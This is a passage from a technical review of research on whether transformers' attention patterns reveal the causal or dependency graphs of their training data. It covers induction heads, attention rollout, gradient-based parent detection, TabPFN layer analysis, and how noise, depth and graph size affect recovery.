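Wei and colleagues also compared the matrices without any softmax, after subtracting the best-fitting column shift. Over 90% of the entries differed by less than 1% of the overall size of log π. This is a loose tolerance, because the overall size is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For ten token values and transition matrices like theirs, 1% of that size is typically about 1.4, or a factor of four in probability. For 50 values it is about 8, a factor of more than 2,000. The column softmax is more informative about the probabilities that matter, but it hides errors in very small ones. Some true entries of log π were near −40, and the learned weights were still moving towards such values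 after tens of thousands of steps.

### Why the match fails for continuous values

Wei and colleagues also tried sequences of continuous vectors. Each child is its parent's vector, rotated (and possibly reflected), shrunk by a factor ρ, and mixed with Gaussian noise. Second-layer attention still identified the parents, but the attention-only design can't reproduce the Bayesian probabilities exactly.

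The query-key matrix has a separate entry for each pair of discrete tokens, so it can give any pair any score. With continuous vectors, it can only produce sums of products between the candidate's coordinates and the child's. The Gaussian log probability contains such a sum, but also a penalty proportional to the squared length of the candidate's vector. The softmax doesn't remove this penalty because it differs between candidates.

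For example, take one-dimensional values with no rotation and ρ = 0.8. The child is 0.8, and the candidate parents are 1 and 2. The first candidate predicts the child perfectly, and the second predicts 1.6. Their scores are:

| Candidate | Product term | Squared-length term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | −0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 3.56 | −3.56 | 0.00 |

The product term alone favors the wrong candidate only because that candidate is larger. The proof shows that no choice of matrix avoids this. The matrix must match the Bayesian product term exactly to account correctly for the noise in the child, so it cannot also supply the penalty.

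Over many examples, the candidates' squared lengths average out to about the same value, so the penalty matters less. This fits the experiments, where the trained models were noticeably worse than the Bayesian calculation with few examples and about as good with 20. Wei and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. Their proof covers only their restricted design, so it doesn't rule out exact inference in a model whose feed-forward layers can compute squared lengths.

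### Chains with an unknown lag

D'Angelo and colleagues studied a simpler kind of changing graph. Every token depends on the token k steps back, and the lag k is drawn for each sequence from a short list such as 1, 2 and 3. The transition matrix again stays the same throughout training. Each prompt contains only one sequence, so the model has to infer the lag from the transitions within it.

They built a three-layer disentangled transformer that does this, and each layer has a distinct attention pattern:

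1. **The first layer** compares the possible parents of each token. Its position block allows attention only at the listed lags, and its value block holds log π. If the current token is sun and the tokens one, two and three steps back are sun, rain and rain, the transition probabilities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, so the attention weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
2. **The second layer** collects these weights from the whole sequence. Each head attends to regularly spaced positions. With lags 1, 2 and 3, one head at position 10 attends to positions 10, 7 and 4, another to 9 and 6, and a third to 8 and 5. The spacing matters because neighboring positions store evidence about different lags in the same coordinates, and averaging them would mix it up.
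3. **The third layer** adds up the evidence for each lag, attends to the token at the winning lag, and copies it. The output matrix then applies the transition probabilities.

This circuit, called a selective induction head, uses evidence from the sequence to choose between several rules for which token to copy, whereas an ordinary induction head always follows the same rule.

Only the third layer's pattern shows the inferred graph, and it is easy to misread. The last position attends to the parent of the next token, not to its own parent, so every arrow is one step too short. If the lag is 1, each position attends to itself. The readout for fixed graphs treats such positions as having no parent, so it would turn a perfectly recovered chain into a graph without arrows. Pooling the layers would be worse because it would add many false arrows from the second layer's regular stripes, which come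 from how the circuit stores evidence.

Third-layer attention also isn't a good measure of confidence. The optimal solution is again Bayesian model averaging, which multiplies the probabilities of all transitions. The circuit instead averages the first-layer weights for each lag, multiplies the averages by a large number β, and applies a softmax. With the three observations from the weather example, the averages would be 0.625 and 0.375. At β = 100, the value in the constructed model, nearly all attention goes to the first candidate, although its actual probability is only 0.875.

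For long sequences, the circuit should choose the same lag as maximum likelihood. This requires the true lag to have the highest average weight. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that it does for two lags and a few other special cases. For the general case, they rely on simulations, in which the true lag always had the highest average weight across 1,000 random transition matrices and 12 possible lags.

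Trained three-layer models, both disentangled and standard, predicted as well as the construction on sequences of 128 tokens, each with five possible values. Their first-layer and third-layer patterns were nearly identical to the constructed ones, and the second layer had similar diagonal stripes in a different arrangement. When the second layer had fewer heads than there were lags, trained models did better than the matching construction. They did this by combining the evidence in a way that D'Angelo and colleagues couldn't interpret, though the lag was still visible in the third layer.

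### Are three layers necessary?

In experiments by D'Angelo and colleagues, two-layer attention-only transformers failed on lags 1, 2 and 3 with every combination of heads they tried, up to three per layer. Models with more than three layers did no better than three-layer models.

With enough heads, two layers should suffice. Wei and colleagues remark that a small modification of their construction handles this task. The first layer could have one head for every distance, so that each position stores its own token and those one step back, two steps back, and so on. To test lag k, the last position T compares its stored tokens with those stored at position T − k + 1. Pairing each token in the first list with the one a step further back in the second matches every child with its candidate parent. Adding the log probabilities of these pairs gives the exact log-likelihood of lag k. For 128 tokens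 and lags up to 3, using all the evidence takes 126 first-layer heads. The third layer therefore reduces the number of heads needed, and the failed experiments don't prove that the task requires it.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers with feed-forward layers can represent induction heads for Markov chains of any order, where the order is the number of previous tokens that the next one depends on. A chain with lag 3 is a special third-order chain, so such a model could instead count what followed each combination of three tokens. But with five possible token values, there are 125 combinations and 625 transition probabilities, far too many to estimate from 128 tokens. The selective induction head needs less data because it only has to choose between three lags.

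### What the weights still reveal

The tasks differ in what changes between contexts, and so in what an observer can learn without running the model:

| Study | Changes with each context | Readable from weights in the simplified models | Requires attention on a particular input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | transition matrix | the graph | which positions have a matching parent value |
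| Wei and colleagues | tree | the transition matrix and the rule for gathering examples | each position's parent |
| D'Angelo and colleagues | lag | the transition matrix and the list of possible lags | the lag of this sequence |

When the graph changes between contexts, the weights contain at most the list of possible lags, which narrows the graph to a few options. In the random-tree task, the weights allow any earlier position to be a parent.

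A transformer can infer something without the result appearing as an arrow in its attention pattern. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained two-layer models on groups of three tokens in shuffled order, in which one token was the common cause of the other two. When the input so far contained only the two effects, the models' residual stream contained an estimate of the cause's value, even though there was no cause token yet to attend to. Changing that estimate changed the models' predictions as Bayes' rule requires.

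A rule learned in training also carries over assumptions from the training data. Feder and Urbanke scrambled the token labels of a source so that it no longer fit the family their transformer had trained on. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's extra loss was 2.309 bits per token, almost the same as the 2.299 bits of a Bayesian predictor still based on the old family. They measured predictions rather than attention, but the selective induction head has the same limitation built into its weights. Given a chain with lag 4, a model built for lags 1, 2 and 3 would still divide its third-layer attention among those three, and chance differences in their scores could make one of them appear strongly favored.

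## Does the readout survive in deeper transformers?

The readout often fails in deeper transformers. In a model with several layers, attention shows which position a head reads from, but the information at that position may have come from another one. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, attention recovered the graph fairly well in one-layer models but showed little of it in four-layer models, even though the four-layer models had often learned more of the graph. In some deeper models, though, some or all of the attention still follows the structure of the data.

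### How layers mix tokens

Take a chain of three tokens in which each position is the parent of the next. The first two tokens are rain and sun. A model has two attention layers, and in both, every position after the first attends only to the position before it.

In the first layer, position 2 copies rain from position 1, so it then holds its own value, sun, and the copied value, rain. In the second layer, position 3 attends to position 2 and could pick up either. The second layer's value matrix decides which:

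| What the value matrix passes on | What position 3 receives | Where it came from | Attention from 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the position's own value | sun | position 2, the parent | 1 |
| the value copied in layer one | rain | position 1, the grandparent | 1 |

The attention patterns are identical in both cases.

Low attention to a parent can be just as misleading. In the first layer, position 3 copied "sun" from position 2, and the residual stream carries that copy to later layers without further attention. A later position that uses "sun" can then get it from position 3 instead of position 2.

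A multilayer perceptron could also compute at position 2 whether the two values stored there are the same. If attention then copies the result to position 3, the information it receives depends on both earlier tokens, but no attention weight shows the comparison that combined them.

A one-layer model has fewer of these problems because its keys and values are computed from the input tokens before attention mixes information across positions.

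### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back through the layers to the input tokens. The simpler one is attention rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the formula for one layer as

½ × (attention pattern averaged over heads) + ½ × (identity matrix).

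The identity matrix represents the residual stream, which carries each position's existing information forward. Multiplying these matrices across all layers gives a single table relating final positions to input tokens.

For the three-token chain, with position 1 attending to itself, the row for position 3 works out as follows:

| Number of layers | Position 1 (grandparent) | Position 2 (parent) | Position 3 (itself) |
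|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

With three layers, rollout ranks position 3's grandparent above its parent, even though position 3 attends only to its parent in every layer. On a long chain with four such layers, the grandparent would get the most weight, 0.375 against 0.25 for the parent.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the value matrices, which rollout ignores. The grandparent's value reaches position 3 if every layer passes on everything it receives, but it may not if the later layers pass on something else. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes rollout's assumption that token identities combine linearly according to the attention weights. Rollout also leaves out the multilayer perceptrons, and it can't show one head cancelling another because its weights are all nonnegative. It gives the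 same result whichever output we want to explain, such as a prediction of rain or of sun.

The other method, attention flow, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token to each final position. On the three-layer chain, it assigns equal flow to the parent and grandparent.

Abnar and Zuidema found that attention rollout and attention flow agree better with importance scores from token deletion and gradients than raw attention does. But both methods are designed to identify every token whose information may have reached a position, so even a perfect version would return all of a token's ancestors, not just the parents needed to recover the graph.

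### Using gradients to find parents

Wang and colleagues measure how the model's output responds to its inputs, without using the attention patterns. Their data are time series, with one token for each variable at each recent time step, and the transformer predicts every variable's value at the next step. The basic simulation has 10 variables and a maximum lag of 5, so each target has 50 candidate parents, of which about three are real.

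Their theorem uses a quantity called the score gradient energy. For target i and candidate j at lag ℓ, it is the average of

(∂ log p(target i | all past values) ÷ ∂(value of j at lag ℓ))².

This measures how much the target's predicted distribution shifts when one past value changes slightly and all the others stay the same. The theorem states that the candidate is a parent exactly when this energy is above zero. It assumes the following:

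- **Conditional exogeneity.** Once we know the target's parents, any unobserved influences on the target are independent of the other past values.
- **No instantaneous effects.** Every cause comes at least one time step before its effect.
- **A long enough window.** The model's input includes all the parents.
- **Faithfulness.** No dependence in the graph cancels out exactly in the data.

The proof also needs smooth probability densities and inputs that can vary separately, so that one can change while the rest stay fixed.

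One direction of the proof uses conditional exogeneity. Given the parents, the target's distribution doesn't depend on any other past value, so the derivative for a non-parent is zero. For the other direction, zero energy for a real parent would make the target independent of that parent given all the other inputs, which faithfulness rules out.

For example, suppose each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.36. The energy is the squared gradient divided by the noise variance, so the parent's energy is 0.64 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 1.8. The grandparent's energy is zero because the parent stays fixed while the grandparent changes. By contrast, the pairwise score that drives gradient descent in the single-parent task was positive for grandparents.

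The energy can also detect parents that are hard to find one at a time. If a target is the product of two independent standard normal variables plus noise of variance 1, its correlation with each of them is zero. But each has an energy of 1, because changing one factor changes the product whenever the other isn't zero.

### From the theorem to a trained model

The theorem is about the true distribution of the data, so it applies to any model that has learned that distribution well. When Wang and colleagues replaced the transformer with a small convolutional network, the results were comparable in many settings. In their tests on benchmarks based on real air-quality, traffic and medical data, a one-layer, one-head transformer had AUROCs of 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72, and a simple two-layer perceptron had 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87. The title *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* therefore attributes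 more to the architecture than the theorem or these results support.

They approximate the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards from a prediction in a single pass, with adjusted rules for attention and normalization, and gives each input a relevance score. They average the absolute scores over many samples and keep the few highest-scoring candidates for each target. To check the scores, they shift each input by one standard deviation and find that the change in the prediction correlates strongly with the relevance score.

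The approximation loses part of the theorem's guarantee. Because the models minimize squared error, they learn only the target's average. A parent that changes the target's noise level without changing its average has positive energy in theory but would get no score in practice.

On the basic linear simulation, this readout had a precision of 0.91, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.95. It selects three arrows for each of ten targets, or 30 in total, and there were about 27 true arrows. It found all of them, and its only errors came from having to select 30. F1 stayed between 0.95 and 0.98 on linear data with maximum lags of 10, 25 and 50, but was much lower, from 0.40 to 0.73, on the other functional forms tested.

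### One layer against four

To test the effect of depth, Wang and colleagues compared one-layer and four-layer transformers, all with four heads per layer. Graphs read from attention were much more accurate in the one-layer models, and closer to the graphs from relevance scores. In the four-layer models, attention revealed little about the graph.

The order reversed with relevance scores, which recovered the graph better from four-layer models than from one-layer models on nonlinear data and on data with long lags. The deeper models had learned more of the graph, but less of it was visible in their attention.

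They show this comparison only as a chart, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. They attribute the gap to mixing between layers, which is a natural explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause because a four-layer model also has four times as many heads and multilayer perceptrons. It also doesn't show whether a particular layer of a deep model might still show the graph.

### TabPFN's attention, layer by layer

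*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* examined each layer of TabPFN v2, the pretrained model for tables, which has 12 layers of 6 heads. The datasets came from 300 synthetic linear causal models with 5 to 12 variables and 300 more with nonlinear effects. Each dataset had 150 training rows and 50 test rows. TabPFN represents the features (the input columns) and the target as tokens, so its attention weights can serve as scores for possible arrows in the causal graph.

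For arrows into the target, the study averaged the target's attention over the six heads and computed the AUROC for telling parents from other features. These are the results on linear data, for the classification and regression versions of TabPFN, with layers numbered from 0:

| Version | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layers 2–3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
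| Classification | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.44–0.45 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Regression | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The target's parents become visible in the attention weights at layer 4 in regression and at layer 5 in classification. In layer 1 of the regression model, the target attends less to its parents than to other features, so treating the highest weights there as causal arrows would do much worse than chance.

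In this model, later layers are easier to read than early ones. One likely reason is that each dataset has its own graph, which TabPFN has to infer before its attention can reflect it. Similarly, in the random-tree task of Wei and colleagues, the tree appeared only in the second layer. Another likely reason is that TabPFN takes its prediction from the target token, so that token has to collect the useful information by the end of the last layer.

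The late layers also separate parents from more distant ancestors. At layer 11, parents received an average attention of 0.276, while indirect ancestors and unrelated features each received about 0.076. Parents with positive and negative effects received nearly the same attention, 0.282 and 0.272, so attention doesn't show the sign of an effect.

The test was easier than reading a whole graph, though. The target was always last in the causal order, so it had no children. A child is often a good predictor of its parent, but these datasets can't show whether TabPFN would also attend to children. In the study, TabPFN also grouped features in pairs, so a token didn't always correspond to a single variable.

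### What a trained probe adds

Single heads were almost useless for detecting arrows between features. Their mean AUROC was 0.512 in classification and 0.520 in regression, and the best head in either reached only 0.647. The next test used a probe, a small model that predicts a property from another model's internals. This probe was a logistic regression that used the six heads' attention weights for a pair of features to predict whether the pair had an arrow. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.68 in every layer.

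A probe can find patterns that no single head shows. Suppose one head attends to parents and to a few features that attract attention from everywhere, while another head attends only to those few features. Subtracting the second head's weights from the first's would leave the parents. A logistic regression can learn this subtraction, but an average over heads can't.

Training the probe requires labelled arrows, so it needs datasets whose graphs are already known. A successful probe may be using a shortcut, and its success doesn't prove that TabPFN combines its heads the way the probe does.

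If the probe compared pairs from different datasets, graph size could serve as a shortcut. True arrows make up a larger share of the candidate pairs in small graphs, and attention weights tend to be larger when there are fewer tokens. With equal numbers of 5-variable and 12-variable chains, graph size alone would give an AUROC of about 0.57 for arrows between features.

The results for the target's parents suggest that the probe's scores are not directly comparable with the others. At layer 11, a probe on all six heads scored 0.889 in classification and 0.973 in regression, slightly below the plain averages of 0.926 and 0.983. A logistic regression can copy an average by weighting all heads equally, so it should not do worse on the same measure. The study calculated the plain averages within each causal model, which removes any effect of its size. Shuffling the labels within each graph and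 retraining the probe would show how much of the 0.60 to 0.68 comes from size.

### Attention that follows a tree

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, found a deeper model whose attention matches the structure of its data in every layer. Each sequence is generated by a tree. A root symbol produces a pair of symbols, each of these produces another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 leaves. Only the leaves appear in the sequence, so every parent is hidden.

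They trained transformers with four layers and one head per layer to fill in a masked leaf. Without a causal mask, positions could attend in both directions. Averaged over 10,000 sequences, the attention patterns formed blocks that matched the branches of the tree. Successive layers combined larger groups of leaves, as one would when working up the tree from the bottom.

The best evidence comes from an experiment called hierarchical filtering. It removes the upper part of the tree's structure by drawing all the symbols at level k independently given the root, while keeping each symbol's probabilities the same. Below that level, the tree grows as before. The result is strongly related blocks of 8 leaves for k = 1, 4 for k = 2 and 2 for k = 3. For k = 4, the leaves are independent given the root.

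The same architecture developed different attention patterns when trained on these datasets. For k = 4, attention was almost uniform. For k = 3, it focused on nearest neighbors, and the blocks grew as k got smaller. Because only the data changed, the architecture alone can't explain the blocks.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also trained probes to identify each leaf's hidden ancestors from the vector at that leaf's position. Probes on the first layer's vectors could identify the nearest ancestor, and each further layer added about one more level. These probes have better controls than the one for TabPFN. The same kind of probe, trained on the same examples, did well at one layer and badly at another, so it can't have been computing the ancestors by itself. In models trained on filtered data, probes could recover ancestors only up to the level where the filtering began.

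The transformers' predicted probabilities closely matched those of belief propagation, an exact algorithm that passes messages along the tree. The paper constructs weights that let four layers do an equivalent calculation with attention that depends only on position. It presents this as a possible mechanism and doesn't claim that the trained models use exactly these weights.

The patterns were easier to read partly because the tree had the same shape in every sequence and the models had as many layers as the tree had levels. That match isn't necessary for good predictions. Three layers identified the root about as well as four, so at least one layer must have handled more than one level. The attention patterns were also less clear on that task, where the output uses all positions at once, so no single position has to collect all the information.

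The blocks also have to be read differently from the patterns in earlier tasks, because they show which leaves belong to the same branch. A readout that took the largest weight in each row as a parent would draw false arrows between leaves, such as siblings.

### How many layers a higher-order chain needs

In a chain of order k, each token's parents are the k tokens before it, so the two-layer construction of Nichani and colleagues needs k first-layer heads, one per parent. Deeper models can work with fewer heads, but their attention is then harder to read.

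*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi et al., 2024) describes an attention-only model with one head per layer that gathers the parents by doubling the number of tokens each position holds in each layer before the last. In the first layer, each position attends one step back and so holds two tokens. In the second, it attends two steps back, to a position that also holds two tokens, and so holds four. In the third, it attends four steps back and so holds eight, its own token and the seven before it. A final layer compares these stored contexts to find earlier positions that match.

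For order 7, this model attends at distances 1, 2 and 4, although the parents are at distances 1 to 7. Pooling the arrows from the three gathering layers would find three parents and miss four. Rollout over the same layers would give equal weight to all seven parents and to the position itself. This case favors rollout because every layer passes on everything it has collected.

Rajaraman and colleagues put the number of layers at log₂(k + 1), rounded up. This gives one layer for k = 1, but their construction for that case uses two, so the formula seems not to count the final comparing layer.

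They also prove limits on smaller models. A one-layer transformer can't reproduce the counts for an order-3 chain unless its heads and embedding dimensions together grow almost in proportion to the sequence length. A two-layer attention-only model can't find exact matches of the last k tokens with k − 3 or fewer first-layer heads, if first-layer attention depends only on position.

### Several parents in one head

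Layer normalization removes the need for either many heads or many layers. One head can store two parents separately as long as it gives them unequal attention weights. Rajaraman and colleagues use weights that double with each step back, so for order 3, the tokens one, two and three steps back get 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

If those tokens are rain, sun and rain, the head stores 5/7 for rain and 2/7 for sun. No other sequence of three values gives the same result, for the same reason that every whole number has only one binary form. A single average therefore identifies all three parents and their order.

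The model then has to find earlier positions with the same stored average, and an ordinary dot product can pick the wrong ones. The dot product of (5/7, 2/7) with itself is 0.59, but with (1, 0), the average for three rains, it is 0.71. Layer normalization can rescale the vectors to length one. An exact match then scores 1, and the average for three rains scores 0.93. With this step, three layers with one head each are enough for any order.

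*What One Cannot, Two Can* reduces this to two layers. Its first version has two heads in the first layer, one for the context that ends at the current token and one for the context that ends just before it. The weights in both heads triple with each step back. The paper then proves that one head per layer is enough.

On such a head, the readout that takes the largest weight in each row would find only the most distant parent. With order 8 and doubling weights, that parent gets about 0.5 and the nearest one gets 0.004, which is small enough to fall below most cutoffs. The weights also don't measure each parent's influence, since they would be the same even if the nearest parent mattered most.

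These constructions prove that compact solutions exist, but training may not find them. The gradient descent proof in *What One Cannot, Two Can* covers only chains of order 1. In experiments by Rajaraman and colleagues, two-layer models with one head per layer learned chains up to order 4, and three-layer models learned order 8, the highest tested. Edelman and colleagues had found that single-head models couldn't get past predicting from the previous token, but Rajaraman's models trained for longer.

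Rajaraman and colleagues found that first-layer attention in a trained attention-only model varied little between inputs for order 1, but varied more for higher orders. A readout based on positions alone would therefore miss part of what those heads do at higher orders.

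## How do noise, hidden variables and graph size affect recovery?

A graph is easiest to recover from attention when each child depends strongly but not perfectly on its parent, and the data contain many nearly independent examples of that dependence. Hidden variables are a harder problem because they can create false arrows that more data won't remove. Larger graphs take longer to learn, and most of the attention readouts described so far come from graphs with 20 or fewer positions.

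"Noise" can refer to several problems. Transitions can be random, so a child's value doesn't always follow from its parent's. Scores estimated from limited data contain errors. Variables missing from the data can influence the observed ones.

### Randomness in the transitions

In the earlier two-state chain, the correlation between parent and child is +r in half the matrices and −r in the rest. In the proof by Nichani and colleagues, the parent's score is r² and the next-highest score, for the position three steps back, is r⁴. At the start of training, the difference between these scores determines how much faster the parent's entry grows.

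| r | Chance that child copies parent (if +r) | Parent, r² | Three steps back, r⁴ | Difference | Difference guaranteed by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.082 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.031 |
| 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.640 | 0.410 | 0.230 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.154 | 0.00025 |
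| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.020 | under 0.000001 |

The difference is largest when r² is one half. It shrinks near r = 0 because the child barely depends on its parent, and near r = 1 because tokens copy (or flip) so reliably that a distant ancestor is almost as informative as the parent. At exactly r = 1 the two scores tie, so recovery requires some randomness.

Two of the theorem's assumptions exclude these extremes. The lower bound on transition probabilities requires γ to be below 1 − r, which rules out perfect copying. The non-degeneracy condition requires γ to be at most about 1.41r, which rules out independence. The guarantee in the last column uses the largest γ that both conditions allow. It peaks near r = 0.41, while the actual difference peaks at r = 0.71, so it is a poor guide to which data are easiest.

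Wei and colleagues' recovery theorem, which covers graphs that change between prompts, excludes the same extremes. It requires every transition to have some minimum probability and each parent to share some information with its child.

We don't know how closely trained models follow this curve. The single-parent experiments of Nichani and colleagues and the discrete experiments of Wei and colleagues both use a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, and neither paper compares recovery at different levels of randomness.

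### How many independent samples a sequence contains

The gradient on the position block contains both the scores and an error. In the proof, this error is at most on the order of one over the square root of the effective sequence length. It must be smaller than the guaranteed difference between the parent's score and its competitors' scores, which is γ³/(2S) for S token values. Halving γ therefore multiplies the effective length the proof needs by at least 64, and doubling the number of token values multiplies it by at least four.

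This error arises because the model makes each prediction from a single sequence, whose token frequencies differ from the stationary probabilities. Only sequences with more independent samples reduce it. Training on more sequences would not remove it, because the theorem already averages over every possible sequence.

Effective sequence length is the number of positions divided by the largest number of leaves on any tree. Leaving aside the uniformly drawn last token, a chain of 100 positions has one leaf and an effective length of 100. In a star, position 1 is the parent of all the others, so a star with 99 leaves has an effective length of 100/99, or about 1. The theorem guarantees nothing for a star, however many leaves it has.

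The theorem's restriction reflects a real difficulty in this case. Suppose position 1 of the star is rain in the sun-and-rain example. All 99 children are then drawn from the rain row of the transition matrix, and about 70 of them are rain. If the last token is also rain, the token frequencies already give the right prediction, but if it is sun, the sequence contains no example of what follows sun.

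Copying the parent's value wouldn't help in either case, because every child would store "rain" and the second layer couldn't tell the children apart. When the gradient formula uses the star's own token frequencies in place of the stationary probabilities, every candidate parent, including the true one, scores about zero, so the loss gives the simplified model almost no gradient toward learning this graph.

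Counting leaves can be too pessimistic for other graphs, though. Cheng and colleagues use a finer measure,

T² ÷ (sum over all pairs i, j of λ^d(i, j)),

where d(i, j) is the number of arrows on the shortest path between two positions, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much dependence survives each step. Unconnected pairs add nothing to the sum. Here are both measures, with λ = 0.5 for the second:

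| Graph | Positions | Effective length by leaves | Effective length by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 separate parent-child pairs | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Chain | 100 | 100 | 34 |
| Star | 100 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Full binary tree | 127 | 2.0 | 31 |

The binary tree looks nearly as bad as the star if we count leaves, but it is almost as good as the chain if we measure the distance between them, because most of its leaves are many steps apart.

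The distance measure also shows that near-deterministic transitions reduce the effective number of samples. In the two-state chain, λ equals r. A chain of 100 positions is equivalent to about 82 independent samples at r = 0.1, but only about 6 at r = 0.9. So as r approaches 1, the parent's lead shrinks and there are fewer effective samples to detect it with.

### Errors in estimated scores

Cheng and colleagues train attention on scores computed beforehand, so errors in those scores can directly affect the recovered graph. Their theorems require each error to be less than a quarter of the information gap between the best and second-best candidates, which ensures that errors can't change which candidate scores highest at a position with parents.

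Roots are more vulnerable to estimation error than other positions. Their true scores are all zero, so any differences between their estimated scores come only from error. Gradient ascent still slowly moves attention to the candidate with the largest estimate. The theorem bounds this drift only until the other positions are guaranteed to have converged. With enough further training, a root would put nearly all its attention on one arbitrary position, and the readout would assign it a false parent.

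The recovered graph therefore depends on when training stops. If the true parents lead by 0.1 and a root's best candidate leads by 0.01 only because of error, the false arrow takes roughly ten times as long to form as the true ones. Stopping after the true arrows form but before the false one does gives the right graph.

Even when two variables are independent, the estimate of their ordinary chi-squared mutual information from n sequences averages about (S − 1)²/n, where S is the number of values each variable can take. With ten values and 1,000 sequences, this average is 0.08, which is enough to hide a weak parent. With three values and 10,000 samples, as in Cheng and colleagues' comparison with established methods, it is only 0.0004. Adding positions makes the problem worse, because the largest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the largest of a few.

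### More examples of the same graph

When a prompt contains several sequences from the same graph, each one adds evidence about the parents. The two-state chain gives a rough idea of how many are needed. If children copy their parents with probability 0.9 and the model has learned this probability, each sequence adds 0.176 on average to the log odds of the parent over the grandparent. The odds are typically about 6 to 1 after ten sequences and 34 to 1 after twenty.

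Randomness has the same effect here as before. A model would need about 17 examples to reach typical odds of 20 to 1 at r = 0.8, but about 330 at r = 0.1 and about 115 at r = 0.99.

Wei and colleagues trained a model with ten token values and sequences of 15 tokens, using 1 to 20 examples per prompt, and then varied the number of examples at test time. They measured the parent-selection loss, which is zero when all the attention is on true parents. It fell rapidly towards zero as they added examples, and mostly stayed close to the loss of the exact Bayesian calculation.

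Models trained with fewer examples came closer to the Bayesian calculation across different test sizes. This is probably because many examples make the right parent obvious even when the learned log probabilities are somewhat wrong, so training does little to correct the errors.

In this test, Wei and colleagues set the first layer to its constructed weights, which gather the examples perfectly. The test therefore measures how well the learned table of log probabilities uses extra examples, but not whether a fully trained model could gather them all. In one run on continuous vectors, the Bayesian loss was zero to four decimal places, while the trained transformer's was 0.44, equivalent to a typical weight of 0.64 on the true parent. The data in that run were sufficient to identify the parents almost perfectly, so the shortfall came from the model.

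Longer sequences make each parent harder to find from the same number of examples. With ten examples and five token values, the exact Bayesian calculation typically gave the true parent a weight of 0.95 for sequences of five tokens and 0.71 for sequences of ten. Part of the drop is probably because later positions have more possible parents to rule out, but the two runs may also have used different transition matrices.

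The number of token values had less effect on how well the weights matched the transition matrix. With the column softmax, which removes shifts that don't affect attention, the error was 0.035 for 10 values, 0.047 for 30 and 0.048 for 50. These figures are averages per token value, so the total error still grew with the number of values.

### Training time

Cheng and colleagues prove that their training objective is close to its maximum after at most

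4KT² log T ÷ (ηΔ) + 4KT I log(I/ε) ÷ (ηΔε)

steps. K is the number of heads, T the number of positions, η the learning rate, Δ the information gap, I an upper limit on the scores, and ε the attention error that we are willing to accept. For a fixed ε, the first term dominates as graphs grow.

We can see where T² log T comes from by following one entry of the position block:

1. At the start, a late position gives each candidate a weight of about 1/T. An entry's gradient is proportional to its current weight, so growth begins slowly.
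2. The objective averages over all T positions, which divides the gradient by T again.
3. The best candidate's entry has to lead the others by about log T before the softmax gives it most of the weight.

Increasing the number of positions from 20 to 100 multiplies this term by about 38. Step 2 only involves scaling, so a learning rate that grows with T would remove one factor of T from the bound.

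To test the bound, Cheng and colleagues counted the training epochs needed to reach a chosen error. The count grew in proportion to T² log T when they increased the sequence length T, and in proportion to 1/Δ when they changed the transition table to vary the information gap Δ. They lengthened the sequences by joining copies of the same small one, which kept the gap constant and isolated the effect of length. A larger graph with new connections could also have a smaller gap, and would then need even more epochs.

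The experiments also included sequences of 100 positions, but these runs compared only how quickly different versions of kernel-guided mutual information converged. The chi-squared version had the largest gap and converged fastest, while the KL version had the smallest gap and converged slowest. A larger gap doesn't make the result more accurate, because the leading candidate may not be a parent.

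The bound for next-token training grows much faster. It also contains T² log T, but Nichani and colleagues divide this by the initial size of β₂, which their proof requires to shrink at least as fast as the effective length to the power −3/2. For a chain at a fixed learning rate, the bound is therefore on the order of T^3.5 log T, which increases about 430-fold from 20 positions to 100. This may greatly overstate how much training is actually needed, because ordinary training doesn't hold β₂ fixed while the graph forms.

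### More variables and longer lags

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest tests of graph size, using transformers trained to forecast time series. Their main results use gradient attribution, so they show how much of the graph a model has learned, but not whether anyone could read the graph from its attention.

With 10 variables, increasing the maximum lag from 5 to 50 raises the number of candidate parents for each target from 50 to 500. If three are real, a random guess is right 6% of the time with a maximum lag of 5 and 0.6% of the time with a maximum lag of 50. A method that keeps the same F1 score as the maximum lag increases is solving a much harder problem.

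Wang and colleagues varied the number of variables and the maximum lag separately, each with linear and nonlinear data. In both tests, the transformer had higher F1 scores than the established methods they compared it with. PCMCI, which tests for conditional independence, and VAR-LiNGAM, which fits linear equations with non-Gaussian noise, both got worse as the number of variables increased. The paper shows these results in charts, based on three random seeds per method.

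Some methods ran out of time on the harder datasets, and the overall averages leave those cases out. If the missing cases were the hardest ones, the averages make those methods look better than they are.

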